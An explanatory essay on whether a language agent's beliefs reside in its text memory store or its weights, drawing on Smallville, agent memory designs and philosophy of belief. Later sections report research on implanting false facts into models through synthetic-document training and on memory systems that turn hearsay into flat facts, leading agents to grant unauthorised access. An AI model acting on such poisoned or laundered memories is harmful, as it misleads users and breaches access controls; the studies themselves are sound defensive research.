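# What a Language Agent Believes: Memory-Store Sentences versus Knowledge in the Weights

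## What a language agent stores in text and what it stores in weights

A language agent is a language model that a program runs repeatedly, supplying it with observations and stored notes and turning its output into actions. The model is a neural network that takes in text and produces a continuation. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine the continuation, and they normally stay fixed afterward. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes language models as stateless, meaning that nothing carries over from one call to the next, so each call depends on the same weights plus the text the program supplies.

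Developers give an agent a past by keeping a record outside the model, usually in ordinary English. A coding agent may have a file of notes about a software project, and a character in a simulated town may have a list of everything that has happened to her since the simulation began. Such a file or database is the agent's memory store, and each entry is a memory sentence. Anyone with access can read the memory store. The model's weights also hold a great deal of information, such as capital cities, programming languages and what people eat for breakfast, but nobody can read it off as a list of sentences.

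Philosophers use the word "belief" for the attitude of taking something to be true. Only a few of an adult's beliefs are at the front of the mind at any moment, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief notes. Someone thinking about lunch still believes that it is the 21st century. Most beliefs, then, are in some sense stored, and a language agent stores information in two very different places, text and weights.

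### The agent loop in Smallville

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the best-known examples, a small simulated town called Smallville with twenty-five characters. A single model, the gpt3.5-turbo version of ChatGPT, generated all their behaviour. Text distinguished Isabella Rodriguez, who works at Hobbs Cafe, from Klaus Mueller, who is writing a research paper on gentrification. The researchers wrote a one-paragraph biography for each character, and the program split it at the semicolons and stored each phrase as an initial memory.

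From there the program runs a cycle that begins with observation. At each time step, it describes what is happening near the character and adds the descriptions to a list called the memory stream, which is this system's memory store. Each entry consists of a sentence, the time it was created and the time it was last used. Isabella's stream might include "The refrigerator is empty" and a note that Maria Lopez is studying for a chemistry test over coffee. The stream soon grows too long to give to the model in full, so the program scores the entries and passes on only the top-ranked ones.

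Some entries come from the model rather than from events in the town. The program starts a reflection when the importance scores of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times per simulated day. It gives the model the 100 most recent entries and asks for the three most salient questions they could answer. It then retrieves memories relevant to each question and asks the model for general conclusions, with the numbers of the entries that support them. One conclusion was that Klaus is dedicated to his research. The program stores these conclusions in the stream with the observations, so later reflections can build on them.

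The model plans a character's day in five to eight broad chunks, then breaks these into hours and then into stretches of five to fifteen minutes. The plan also goes into the stream. If something unexpected happens, the program asks the model whether the character should react and, if so, has it rewrite the plan from that point. The model then outputs a sentence about what the character is doing now, such as making espresso for a customer. The simulation converts this into movement and switches the coffee machine to "brewing coffee". Nearby characters receive the change as a new observation, and the cycle starts again.

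This cycle does not change the weights. Isabella began with a sentence in memory that gave her the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party, and two simulated days later five characters came to it. Everything the characters learned in between, such as who had accepted and who had offered to help decorate, they learned by adding text to memory.

The agents also relied on knowledge in the weights. When a user set Isabella's stove to "burning", she turned it off and remade her breakfast, and her biography did not need to mention that burning stoves call for attention. But Park and colleagues report that if they gave the model only Klaus's background and the time, and asked what he should do, he would eat lunch at noon, again at 12:30 and again at one. The model had learned in training that people eat lunch around midday, but it needed a written record to tell that Klaus had already eaten.

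### How agents keep notes in 2026

Agents now work outside simulated towns, but their memory stores are still mostly text. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven agent programs, nearly all of them built for writing software. Anthropic's Claude Code keeps a directory of facts for each project in Markdown, a plain-text format. Hermes, from Nous Research, uses two small files, capped at 2,200 and 1,375 characters. In OpenAI's Codex, a background process extracts facts from the records of recent sessions, and a second agent then merges them into files. In seven of the eleven programs, when a conversation nears the limit of what the model can take in, the model writes a summary and continues from it. Two programs, Pi and Mini-SWE-Agent, deliberately keep no memory beyond their session records.

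Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes one such store. The model writes four kinds of notes, covering the user's role and preferences, corrections the user has made, ongoing work and decisions, and where to find outside information. The first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file load at the start of every conversation, and the model opens the more detailed files when it needs them. Users can edit or delete any of these notes. According to the documentation, Claude treats the files "as context, not enforced configuration", so the model takes the notes into account, but the program does not force it to follow them.

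Developers could instead teach an agent by changing its weights. Sumers and colleagues list this among the ways a language agent can learn, but say it costs more and takes longer than storing language. In the rest of this report, the weights stay fixed while the agent runs.

### Context, parametric knowledge and conflict

The context is all the text that the program gives the model in one call: instructions, the current observation, and any retrieved memory sentences. Parametric knowledge is what the model can answer using only its weights, which are also called parameters. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) distinguishes parametric knowledge, which comes from pre-training, from contextual knowledge, which comes from the text present when the trained model runs.

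*AI Meets Brain* (2025) distinguishes parametric memory (the weights), working memory (the context) and explicit external memory (the memory store). The distinction matters because a sentence in the store, even one kept there for months, has no effect on the model's output until the program copies it into the context.

Researchers therefore compare two answers to the same question. The closed-book answer is the one the model gives without the relevant text in its context, and the open-book answer is the one it gives with that text. A context–parametric conflict exists when the answer in the context differs from the one in the model's parametric knowledge. In a conflict, the model follows the context if it gives the answer in the context, and overrides the context if it gives its closed-book answer.

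The word "memory" can be confusing in the research literature. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), like many papers on the subject, uses the term "context-memory conflict", in which "memory" means the weights. To someone who builds agents, memory is the file of notes, which is part of the context in this conflict. The same paper distinguishes this conflict from two others that also occur in agents. Pieces of context can contradict each other, as when a program retrieves two incompatible notes. A model's parametric knowledge can also be inconsistent, so that rewording a question changes the closed-book answer.

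That last possibility makes it harder to establish that a conflict exists, because a model that gives a different street each time has no settled answer for a note to contradict. *Task Matters* (2025) sets a strict test. The model must give the same answer to every rewording of the question when the program always takes the most probable next word, and it must reject the alternatives. The paper treats the items that pass as a conservative lower bound and calls them the model's "parametric beliefs". That label is convenient for experiments, but it assumes that these items are beliefs, which philosophers dispute. "Parametric knowledge" is the safer term, as long as it is understood that some of this "knowledge" is false.

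### Three kinds of memory sentence

Most sentences in the memory store cannot produce this kind of conflict, and it helps to sort them by what information the weights could provide on the same point.

Many entries record private facts, such as "Maria came to the cafe yesterday" or that a certain company's tests need a local database running. The weights cannot contain these facts because no training text included them, so a model without the note can only guess. A private fact can still be unexpected. Sumers and colleagues cite an agent that failed at a household task and then stored the sentence "there is no dishwasher in kitchen". A model may well have learned in training that kitchens tend to have dishwashers, but this is compatible with a particular kitchen not having one.

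Other entries are claims about the shared world, such as a museum's address, a liquid's boiling point, or the name of a country's president. The model can also answer questions about these from its weights alone. When this closed-book answer contradicts the note, at most one of them is right. A recent note may be the correct one, because it can record a change that happened after training ended.

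A memory store can also hold advice on how to act, such as "Always use pnpm, not npm" (two rival tools for installing JavaScript packages), an example from Anthropic's documentation. Advice can conflict with the weights too, if training has given the model a habit of using npm. But an agent that keeps typing "npm" doesn't thereby contradict the note, because the note makes no factual claim. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar distinction between factual memory, which records what an agent has learned about users and its environment, and experiential memory, which improves how it solves problems.

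Only claims about the shared world can put the memory store and the weights in direct factual conflict, and such claims may be fairly uncommon in working memory stores. Claude Code's four kinds of note consist almost entirely of private facts and advice. Smallville is an even clearer example because the town exists only in the simulation, so nothing in the model's training could bear on whether Sam Moore is running for mayor there. An observer could find a character's belief about the mayoral race only in the memory store. Because Smallville's characters seldom face a case in which the choice of store matters, we should be a little wary of drawing general conclusions from them.

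### Three ideas about belief

The language of thought hypothesis holds that thinking takes place in a mental language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* describes thoughts, on this view, as "sentences in the head". In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that language agents fit the hypothesis unusually well, with English as the mental language.

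In the belief box picture, believing that it is raining means having a sentence with that meaning in one's belief box. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* explains that the box is a placeholder for whatever role beliefs play, such as serving as a basis for inference and combining with desires to produce action, and not a particular place in the brain.

Dispositionalism, by contrast, holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act and reason as if it were true. On this view, a stored sentence that matches the belief matters only through its effect on what the believer would do in a range of circumstances.

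### The museum on 51st Street

The rest of this discussion uses one example, from *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998). Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he needs to remember in a notebook that he always carries. He wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, so he looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga makes the same trip using her ordinary memory. Clark and Chalmers then add Twin Otto, a physical duplicate of Otto whose notebook differs only in giving the address as 51st Street, which he wrote by mistake some time ago. Twin Otto walks to 51st Street, and they conclude that he believes the museum is there.

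A language agent that plans outings can take Twin Otto's place in the example. Its memory store contains the sentence "The Museum of Modern Art is on 51st Street", perhaps because a user mistyped the address in an earlier conversation. When asked for the museum's address with no notes in the context, the model answers 53rd Street from its weights, however the question is worded. A user then asks the agent to order a taxi to the museum.

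In the original story, Twin Otto's notebook replaces his biological memory, so he remembers no address that conflicts with the wrong one in the notebook. The agent has both Twin Otto's notebook and Inga's memory. If the program fails to retrieve the note, the taxi will presumably go to 53rd Street, even though the wrong address is still on file. If the program does retrieve it, the model may follow the note and send the taxi to 51st, override it, or point out the discrepancy and ask the user which address is right.

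Which of the two addresses does the agent believe is correct, and could someone tell by reading the sentence about 51st Street in the memory file?

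## The case for the memory store and the case for the weights

The agent with the wrong museum address has two states that could count as its belief about where the museum is. One is the sentence about 51st Street in its memory store. The other is whatever in the weights makes the model answer 53rd Street when no note is in the context. Philosophers have argued for each kind of candidate, mostly in separate papers about different systems, and Simon Goldstein has co-written papers of both kinds.

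### The argument in *AI Wellbeing*

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini ask whether an existing AI system's life can go well or badly for it. Because theories of wellbeing make that depend partly on mental states, they first have to find out whether any system has beliefs and desires. They argue that language agents built like the Smallville characters have both. The best candidate for believing that P, they write, is having a declarative sentence with P as its content in the memory stream, and the best candidate for desiring that P is having a sentence there of the form "You desire that P".

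They go through the main theories of belief to avoid relying on a single one, starting with those that require the least of the believer's inner workings.

For dispositionalism they quote Robert Stalnaker's definition, on which someone believes that P if the actions they are disposed to take would generally get them what they want, supposing that P and the rest of their beliefs were true. Suppose the museum agent wants to get its user to the exhibition. Sending the taxi to 51st Street would do that if the museum were on 51st Street, so an agent disposed to send it there believes, on Stalnaker's definition, that the museum is there. Their own example is Isabella, who by their account met every resident of the town, invited them to her party and asked what activities they would like. They treat this as part of a disposition to bring about a successful party, given what she had observed.

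Some dispositionalists, such as Eric Schwitzgebel, hold that belief involves dispositions to have conscious experiences as well as dispositions to behave and reason in certain ways. On this view, an agent without experiences could be at most a borderline believer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that the extra requirement is well motivated. They argue that if an advanced alien species made contact, we could plausibly know that its members had beliefs while still wondering whether they were conscious.

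Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that to have beliefs is to behave in ways that an interpreter can make sense of as rational. An observer who didn't attribute to Isabella the goal of holding a party would see a long list of conversations with little to connect them. We routinely interpret each other this way. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* gives the example of a friend who avoids meat and campaigns against animal agriculture. When we say that the friend believes eating meat is wrong, we mean a persistent trait, not an episode in the friend's head.

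If these two arguments work, they show that language agents have beliefs, but not that the beliefs are in the memory store. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call both theories "representationally lightweight", because neither requires any particular structure inside the believer, and they accept that on Stalnaker's view a simple game-playing program with no text files could have beliefs. A dispositionalist who watches Isabella turn off a burning stove should credit her with the belief that burning stoves are dangerous, whether or not her memory store contains a sentence about it. To decide what the museum agent believes, the same dispositionalist would want to see where the taxi goes. The sentence in the file would be evidence of the agent's dispositions, and perhaps a cause of them, but not the belief itself.

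Functionalists, who define mental states by the roles they play in a larger system, disagree on the question. David Lewis proposed collecting the platitudes of everyday psychology, such as that people tend to do what they think will get them what they want, and identifying belief with whatever state makes the platitudes true. Developers design a language agent's files to work roughly as these platitudes describe, so Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that Lewis's proposal supports them more or less directly. They concede that psychofunctionalists, who take the roles from the science of human cognition instead, may deny that an agent has beliefs when its internal workings differ so much from ours.

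### Fodor's three conditions

Representationalists can favour one location over another, because they identify a belief with an inner item: a representation that has P as its content and has the right causal powers. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini take their test from Jerry Fodor's *Psychosemantics* (1987). According to Fodor, a psychological theory posits beliefs and desires if it posits states that meet three conditions:

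1. They are semantically evaluable. A belief can be true or false, and a desire can be satisfied or unsatisfied.
2. They have causal powers.
3. The implicit generalizations of common-sense psychology are largely true of them. For example, someone who wants to see an exhibition and believes that it is on 53rd Street will, other things being equal, head for 53rd Street.

English sentences clearly meet the first condition; the one about 51st Street, for example, is false. For the second, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini write that a sentence's presence in memory plays "a direct causal role in shaping" the agent's behavior. For the third, they point out that we can reason about what a language agent will do from its beliefs and desires. They conclude that language agents satisfy the language of thought hypothesis and that their language of thought is English. Part of the appeal is that anyone with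 access can read the sentences in the agent's file, which nobody has ever been able to do with a human head.

To count as a belief, a stored sentence must also play the right role, since "Isabella is hosting a party" could record an event, a wish or a line from a story. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) argues that stored sentences count as beliefs or desires because of the roles that the agent's architecture assigns to them. On theories like Fodor's, the same is true of human minds, where "I am eating" can be the content of a belief or a desire, depending on what the mind does with it.

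A contrived case shows how much depends on a stored sentence's role in the system. Suppose a programmer adds a function that negates every sentence on its way into the store and negates it again on its way out. The file would now contain "The museum is not on 53rd Street", but the agent would still go to 53rd Street. A defender of the store can accept this by saying that the sentence no longer has its ordinary English meaning, though someone who knows the program can translate it. But the defender must then concede that storing a sentence that ordinarily means P is not enough for believing P, because the rest of the system must also treat the sentence as meaning P.

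Fodor's second condition makes the argument depend on an empirical premise. A philosopher can tell without empirical evidence that an English sentence has a truth value, but not that a particular sentence affects what a particular agent does. Even in Smallville, the path from sentence to action is not very direct. When making a decision, each character considers only the top-ranked entries, as *A Case for AI Consciousness* points out, so an entry below the cut-off has no influence on that decision. An entry above it reaches the model as one line in a longer text, and how the model responds depends on the weights.

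Defenders of the store can reply that human memory works the same way. Inga's memory of the address does nothing until she recalls it, and then it works only through the rest of her brain. This seems right, so the argument can survive an agent occasionally ignoring a note. But it would fail if agents often acted against notes they had just retrieved, because those sentences would then lack the causal powers of beliefs. The third condition would fail too, since common-sense psychology predicts that people act on what they believe. Experimenters can test the premise by editing or deleting notes. Smallville is a weak test because nothing in the weights conflicted with the sentence about Isabella's party.

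### The agent and the model inside it

The weights may seem to be the wrong place to look for an agent's beliefs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare the model to a cerebral cortex, which does most of the agent's cognitive processing, while the files record its beliefs, desires, plans and observations. The comparison fits the distinction philosophers draw between the personal and subpersonal levels. "Isabella believes that Maria is coming" describes the agent as a whole. The computation that produces her next sentence is subpersonal, like the firing of neurons in a human, and we don't normally look for a person's opinions in individual neurons.

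But a human cortex stores much of what a person knows as well as processing information. Someone planning a trip draws on beliefs stored in the strengths of her synapses, the connections between neurons, and on anything she has written down. If a language agent's only beliefs are the ones in its text files, it has far fewer to plan with, and it's unclear how much of what a person believes could be put into text at all.

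A defender of the memory store can reply that, on the language of thought hypothesis, a person's beliefs are also sentence-like, and synapses are just the medium in which the brain stores them. If plain sentences seem too all-or-nothing, a developer could attach a probability to each entry.

This supports the idea that beliefs can be sentences, but it doesn't show that the sentences in the file are the only ones the agent has. If a brain can store sentences in its synapses, perhaps a network can store them in its weights. The distinction between levels would then no longer rule out beliefs in the weights, because a belief can belong to the whole agent even when it is stored in a part that we describe, for other purposes, as machinery.

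### Bradley's objections

Adam Bradley's *Cognitive representation and AI wellbeing* (2025) replies directly to the wellbeing argument. Bradley argues that both the behaviour and the architecture of language agents raise doubts about whether they have the relevant mental states. According to *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of the article by the consulting firm OwnYourAI, the objection from behaviour concerns Fodor's third condition, which Bradley thinks Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini pass over too quickly.

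The example is John Lin, a Smallville character whose memory includes the fact that he is married. A person who believes he is married has many subtle dispositions, and John's stilted dialogue and rudimentary married life don't match them well. Bradley suggests a simpler explanation, that John is something like a fictional character.

Smallville ran on gpt3.5-turbo, and a current model would presumably give John a more convincing marriage. This would weaken the objection, but it would also be a problem for the memory-store view, because the stored sentence about the marriage would be the same as before. If that sentence supports the rich dispositions of a married man only when a better model reads it, then the weights contribute much of what makes it a belief about marriage.

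The objection from architecture uses Blockhead, a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block that gives sensible replies to everything by looking them up in an enormous table. Most people judge that Blockhead has no beliefs. According to OwnYourAI, Bradley argues that the design of the Smallville agents treats the language model as a black box, so we could replace the model with a Blockhead that gives the same outputs and the characters would behave just as before. Bradley concludes that if an agent with a Blockhead inside lacks beliefs, the behaviour can't establish that an agent with a language model inside has them.

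A committed interpretationist might accept that the Blockhead agent has beliefs. The case is harder for someone who relies on Fodor's conditions, because the Blockhead agent would have the same file, its sentences would still be true or false, and changing one would still change what the agent did, since the table would return a different entry. One can reply, surely correctly, that real models are nothing like lookup tables, since a table covering every possible conversation would be impossibly large. That reply is a claim about what goes on inside the model, so even a defender of the store needs some account of the model's inner workings, which is also where the case for the weights begins.

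### Facts that the agent never wrote down

Belief-box theories had a problem with unwritten beliefs long before language agents existed. You believe that zebras in the wild don't wear overcoats (an example associated with Dennett), but you had probably never considered the matter, so a sentence about it probably wasn't already stored in your head. You also believe that there are fewer than nine planets in the solar system, fewer than ten, fewer than eleven and so on, and no brain has room for an infinite list. Philosophers call such beliefs tacit. In *Mental Representation* (1978), Hartry Field proposed that the box holds a core of explicit sentences and that their obvious consequences count as beliefs too.

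For a person this works fairly well. The core presumably includes much general knowledge about animals and clothes, and the fact about zebras follows from it. A language agent's file contains almost no general knowledge. To order a taxi to the museum, the agent relies on the facts that taxis need a destination, that an address in New York is no use to a driver in Paris, and that museums close at night. None of these facts is in the file or follows from "The Museum of Modern Art is on 51st Street". Hermes, one of the agents described earlier, has two memory files with a combined limit of 3,575 characters, about a page of text. An agent that believed only what follows from that page could hardly order a taxi. The general facts from which the rest would follow are in the weights.

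A defender of the store might deny that these facts are beliefs. A reasoner can't have everything it relies on as a premise. It also needs rules for getting from premises to conclusions, and if each rule had to be a further premise, the reasoning would never start. Perhaps the model's knowledge about stoves is a rule of this kind, which the agent uses to get from "the stove is burning" to "turn it off" but does not believe.

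In *A Cure for the Common Code?*, Dennett reports a programmer's complaint that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. No line of the program stated this; the pattern emerged from many other instructions. Dennett nevertheless concluded that the complaint could be both true and useful, so a belief need not be written down anywhere. A language model's knowledge is also much more like a premise than the chess program's habit was. The model can state that burning stoves are dangerous, explain why, and draw a different conclusion if it learns that the stove is a stage prop with a light bulb inside.

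Fodor's position makes the problem worse for the memory store. He allowed that some beliefs are merely tacit, but in *Psychosemantics* he insisted that when a belief causes behaviour, the cause must be an explicit representation. Part of what causes Isabella to rush to the stove is the information that such a fire is dangerous. If Fodor is right, something in the system explicitly represents that danger. Nothing in the memory store does, so a representationalist has to look for the representation in the model.

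The argument only adds to the beliefs we can attribute to the agent. It gives no reason to doubt that Klaus's belief that he has already had lunch is a sentence in his memory stream, the only place that information exists. It also doesn't decide between the two museum addresses.

### Representations inside the model

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein set out to show that language models represent the world internally. Using a method like that of the wellbeing paper, they collect conditions from the leading theories of mental representation and compare each with experiments on real models. A representation should carry information about the world, help cause the system's behaviour, and be used in reasoning that follows the patterns of everyday psychology. Structural theories add that the arrangement of the representations must mirror the arrangement of what they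 represent, and for this the paper cites studies of how models encode colours and directions. Other theories require the representations to have come from a selective process like evolution, and Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is such a process.

Their main example concerns the condition about information. On Fred Dretske's strict definition, a state *s* carries the information that *p* if and only if the probability of *p* given *s* is 1, provided certain background conditions hold. Other philosophers require only that *s* raise the probability of *p*. Researchers can test for something close to this with a probe, a small separate program that they train to predict some fact from a model's activations, which are the patterns of numerical activity in the network as it processes text.

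Li and colleagues trained a language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or a description of the board. The model still tended to produce legal moves, and there are far too many possible games for it to have memorized them all. The researchers then trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

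A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, so the causal condition matters. Li and colleagues tested whether the model uses the information by altering the activations for a chosen square, as if the piece there had changed colour, and the model's predicted moves shifted to suit the altered board. This is good evidence that the model has an inner representation of the game that affects what it does.

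This may not be evidence for the weights, though. Goldstein and Levinstein say their hypothesis is about activations, which are temporary, and not about the more permanent weights that encode what the model has learned. Othello-GPT works out the board position from the list of moves in its context, using an ability stored in its weights. A retrieved memory sentence is also part of the context, so the model could presumably form a representation of the museum on 51st Street from a note, just as it can form one of the museum on 53rd Street from training alone. The weights are more like Inga's memory while she is thinking about something else, because they are a lasting state that can produce the active representation when someone asks.

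Goldstein and Levinstein also say that representation is not enough for belief. Nearly every theory also requires dispositions to act, and whether a model has them depends on whether its outputs are stable enough for goals to be their best explanation. They find the behaviour of models in games suggestive but not decisive. The wellbeing paper raises a similar doubt about a language model on its own, whose desires may not be stable enough to make it an agent.

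The program around the model could supply some of what is missing, since it gives the model a lasting goal and the means to pursue it. So the most plausible believer may be the whole system, with some of its information in the file and some in the network. Dung and Thormann (2026) class both of Goldstein's papers as "inflationist", their term for views that give mental states a key role in explaining what language models do. They use "LLM" both for bare models and for applications built on them, and distinguish the two only where it matters. The distinction matters a great deal in the museum case, because 51st Street is in the application's file and 53rd Street is in the model.

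### Standards and depth tests for beliefs in the model

Researchers who look for beliefs inside a model need a way to tell a belief from any other state that happens to correlate with the truth. Herrmann and Levinstein, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), propose four standards:

- **Accuracy.** The representation should generally track the truth on subjects where we have reason to think the model is well informed.
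- **Coherence.** A model that represents a statement as true should not also represent its negation as true, and similar logical relations should hold elsewhere.
- **Uniformity.** The model should represent truth in the same way across different subjects, so that a method for reading its judgements about chemistry also works for street addresses.
- **Use.** The representation should help to determine what the model does.

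In some experiments, a representation satisfied one standard for belief but turned out not to be belief-like. For example, a probe may be very accurate on the statements used to train it but fail when someone adds "not" to them.

The standard of use is much the same as the empirical premise in the argument for the store. Information doesn't count as a belief just because it is in the store or the weights. If the museum agent always followed its notes, the address in the weights would not affect any taxi order while the note was in the context. That would weaken the case for calling that address the agent's belief, just as ignoring the note would weaken the case for the note.

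Treating the whole agent as the believer raises a problem about coherence. Shea, in *Representation and Agency*, argues that agents characteristically have mechanisms for keeping their representations coherent and that they do show some coherence. The museum agent has one address in its memory store and another in its weights, and nothing compares them until the program retrieves the note. Even then, detecting the conflict depends on the model. People can also hold inconsistent beliefs for years, so this doesn't disqualify the agent as a believer, but it does make it harder to attribute one coherent view of the museum to the whole system.

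In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum and colleagues gave models false facts and measured how deeply the models came to believe them. They considered a belief deep if the model used the fact in related tasks, including rough numerical estimates several logical steps away, and kept to it when scrutinizing its own answer or when challenged by a user. They also used probes to check whether the model represented the false fact the same way as its genuine knowledge.

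The team compared implanting a fact by stating it in the prompt, by editing selected weights directly, and by training the model further on documents, written by a language model, that were consistent with the fact. Prompting and direct editing failed to implant facts deeply. Training on documents often produced beliefs that behaved much like genuine knowledge. However, implanted facts that contradicted basic world knowledge remained brittle, and the team could use the probes to distinguish them from genuine knowledge.

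This is probably the most direct evidence in favour of the weights, because a retrieved memory sentence reaches the model in the same way as a fact in a prompt. By these tests, the note about 51st Street would be a shallow belief at best, while 53rd Street would probably be a deep one. But a shallow belief can still be a belief, since someone who heard five minutes ago that the museum had moved may believe it, act on it, and drop it at the first sign of doubt. Many notes in a memory store record this kind of recent, second-hand information, and an agent that refused to give them up when challenged would be worse at its job. Depth may therefore be better evidence of how firmly the system holds a belief than of which belief it holds.

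### One model, many characters

A more basic objection to finding an agent's beliefs in the weights is that a single model voiced all twenty-five residents of Smallville. Isabella and Klaus share the same weights, so the weights can't account for any difference between what the two believe. A developer could also add a character who is a flat-earther. The weights would still encode the fact that the earth is round, but it would be odd to say that this character secretly believes it.

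Training encourages this versatility, because a model trained to predict text has to predict writers who disagree with each other. Given the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was", it will normally continue with Neil Armstrong. But in a pamphlet arguing that the landings were a hoax, the likely next sentence may be false, and the model will predict it better if it can work out what sort of person is writing. There is reason to think that models sometimes form approximate, partial representations of what a writer, or a person mentioned in the text, believes and wants, and that these representations influence the words that follow. A researcher who finds a belief-like state in the activations therefore still has to determine whose belief it is.

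This weakens the inference from "the model knows that P" to "the agent believes that P", but the inference still holds in some cases. The residents of a real town also share most of their beliefs, about stoves and money and the days of the week, and each resident still holds those beliefs. On this reply, knowledge in the weights is available to every character that the model voices, and it becomes a particular character's belief when it stably guides what that character says and does. Isabella relies on the fact that burning stoves are dangerous, and nothing in her biography suggests that she shouldn't know it. The flat-earther doesn't plan voyages around a globe, so the model's knowledge that the Earth is round isn't the flat-earther's belief. A dispositionalist can accept this easily, but a representationalist will want to know what in the system makes the same knowledge one character's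 belief and not another's. The answer will have to mention the context, which contains the character's description.

The objection can also be raised against the memory store. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a novelist who gives her characters beliefs and desires and reasons step by step about what each would do. They don't want to say that these characters have real beliefs, and they explain why by comparing them to a marionette. A marionette's every movement is explained by the puppeteer's mental states about that movement, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that nothing whose behavior is all explained this way has a mind of its own. OwnYourAI reports that Bradley rejects this condition because, if we were living in a simulation, our creator's beliefs might explain what we do, and we would still have minds. Bradley also thinks the condition might exclude language agents, since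 designers write their initial beliefs and desires.

The threat is greater if the model itself has beliefs. When the program prompts the model for Isabella's next action, the model may work out an answer much as the novelist does. If doing so gives it beliefs about her behaviour that explain what she does, then she is a marionette by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's own test, however many sentences are in her memory stream. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini can avoid this conclusion by denying that the model is a believer in its own right, which fits their doubts about its desires. A defender of the weights could instead say that the agent is the only believer and that some of its beliefs are in the model.

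What the museum agent believes depends a good deal on how the developer has described it. If its instructions present it simply as a helpful travel assistant, its role allows it to know the museum's real address, and it may plausibly believe that the museum is on 53rd Street. If they present it as a time traveller from 1890, decades before the museum opened, the model will still have the address in its weights, but the character should not know it.

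## How a sentence gets into memory and back to the model

Before the sentence about 51st Street can affect where the taxi goes, the program has to store it, keep it through later changes to the file, and find it when the user asks for the taxi. Developers often use a language model for each of these steps. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes this as a feedback loop, because the agent's decisions determine what goes into the store and the stored text then shapes later decisions. Training can therefore influence the memory store before a note conflicts with the weights.

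### Writing the note

Many programs give a model the conversation and ask it for short facts worth keeping, so the model chooses both the facts and the wording. A simpler program could save every message.

Park and colleagues noticed that the Smallville characters sometimes embellished what they knew. Isabella knew that Sam Moore was running for mayor, but she added that he would make an announcement the next day, which she and Sam had never discussed. Yuriko Yamamoto described her neighbour Adam Smith as an economist who "authored Wealth of Nations", confusing him with the eighteenth-century economist of the same name, who appeared in the model's training data. Both errors were in what the characters said, not in the memory stream. But the program also stores conversations, so if Yuriko had told another resident about the book, the claim could have entered that resident's memory.

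*HaluMem* (2025) checked the stored text itself, testing commercial and open-source memory systems on long artificial dialogues for which the correct memories were known. Of the five systems whose entries the researchers could inspect, four extracted fewer than 60% of the facts they should have, and none scored above 62% for the accuracy of what it extracted.

Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, compared 400 unedited notes with the preceding conversations. Between 17% and 21% of the notes remained unsupported even after a search of the earlier conversation for further evidence. One conversation contained separate statements that a user named Sharon Brown aspired to set up a sports academy and that she had a supportive social network. In the note, she was actively building the academy and her network supported this effort. Both changes make the story more connected, and the model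 presumably made them because of what it had learned about people with ambitions. When Liu and Zhao used language models to screen the notes, the screeners missed 59% to 90% of the unsupported ones, depending on the model and method.

A note can also mislead by leaving something out. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a note that shortens "deathly allergic to peanuts" to "allergic to peanuts". One of the paper's tests describes a man called Sylas who draws elaborate maps only if he has just finished a negotiation. A system that stores only "Sylas draws elaborate maps" will wrongly predict that he would draw one after meditating.

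Mistakes made at this stage tend to last. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted errors in an agent's notes and followed them through the rest of a dialogue. By the end, 80% of the distorted facts were still in memory, and distortions raised the rate of wrong answers by 43 percentage points. Without feedback on its answers, the model detected no error in two thirds of the distortion cases.

In the museum example, a model that knows the real address might also have corrected the user's slip and written "53rd Street" in the note, leaving no conflict to study.

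### How a remark becomes a fact

In some programs, a model consolidates memories by rewriting conversations or older notes as tidier entries. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested what this does to hearsay. A user mentions in passing that Alice has been promoted to admin, but her true clearance is viewer, the lowest of four levels, below editor, admin and owner. The memory system processes the remark, and in a later session an access-control agent receives the stored record and must grant, deny or escalate Alice's requests.

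Kwon compared two products that consolidate, Mem0 and LangMem, with a control that stores every message word for word. Both products turned all five versions of the remark into a plain statement of fact with no mention of who had said it, and the control never did. One version mentioned Alice's promotion "last Friday" in the middle of a complaint about the coffee machine. Mem0 stored this as "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026." Given records like this, the agent granted every request that admin clearance would cover.

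Most of the planted sentences were confident, such as "FYI Alice got bumped up to admin yesterday", although Kwon describes the remarks as hedged. These sentences mainly lost the information that a user had said so in passing. A separate test of Zep, which stores facts as a network of links, used explicitly doubtful statements about twelve invented people. Zep never turned "probably an admin" into a flat fact, but it turned rumours into flat facts in eleven of twelve cases and dropped the attribution from attributed claims in all twelve.

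Losing the doubt can change what an agent does. Kwon also put the claim about Alice directly into the prompt. When it read "Alice's clearance is admin", five models each granted 81% of the requests in the test, all of which were unauthorised. Adding "probably" cut the rate to zero for two models and to between 24% and 40% for the others. Naming a source made little difference to most models, and four of the five granted requests as often with "reportedly" as with a flat assertion.

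This can happen without anyone planting a falsehood. In another set of sessions, Alice really had been promoted and then lost the role, but the memory system never received the conversation in which she lost it. Both products kept the promotion as a current fact. Kwon constructed all these scenarios, so they show how the failure works but not how common it is in practice.

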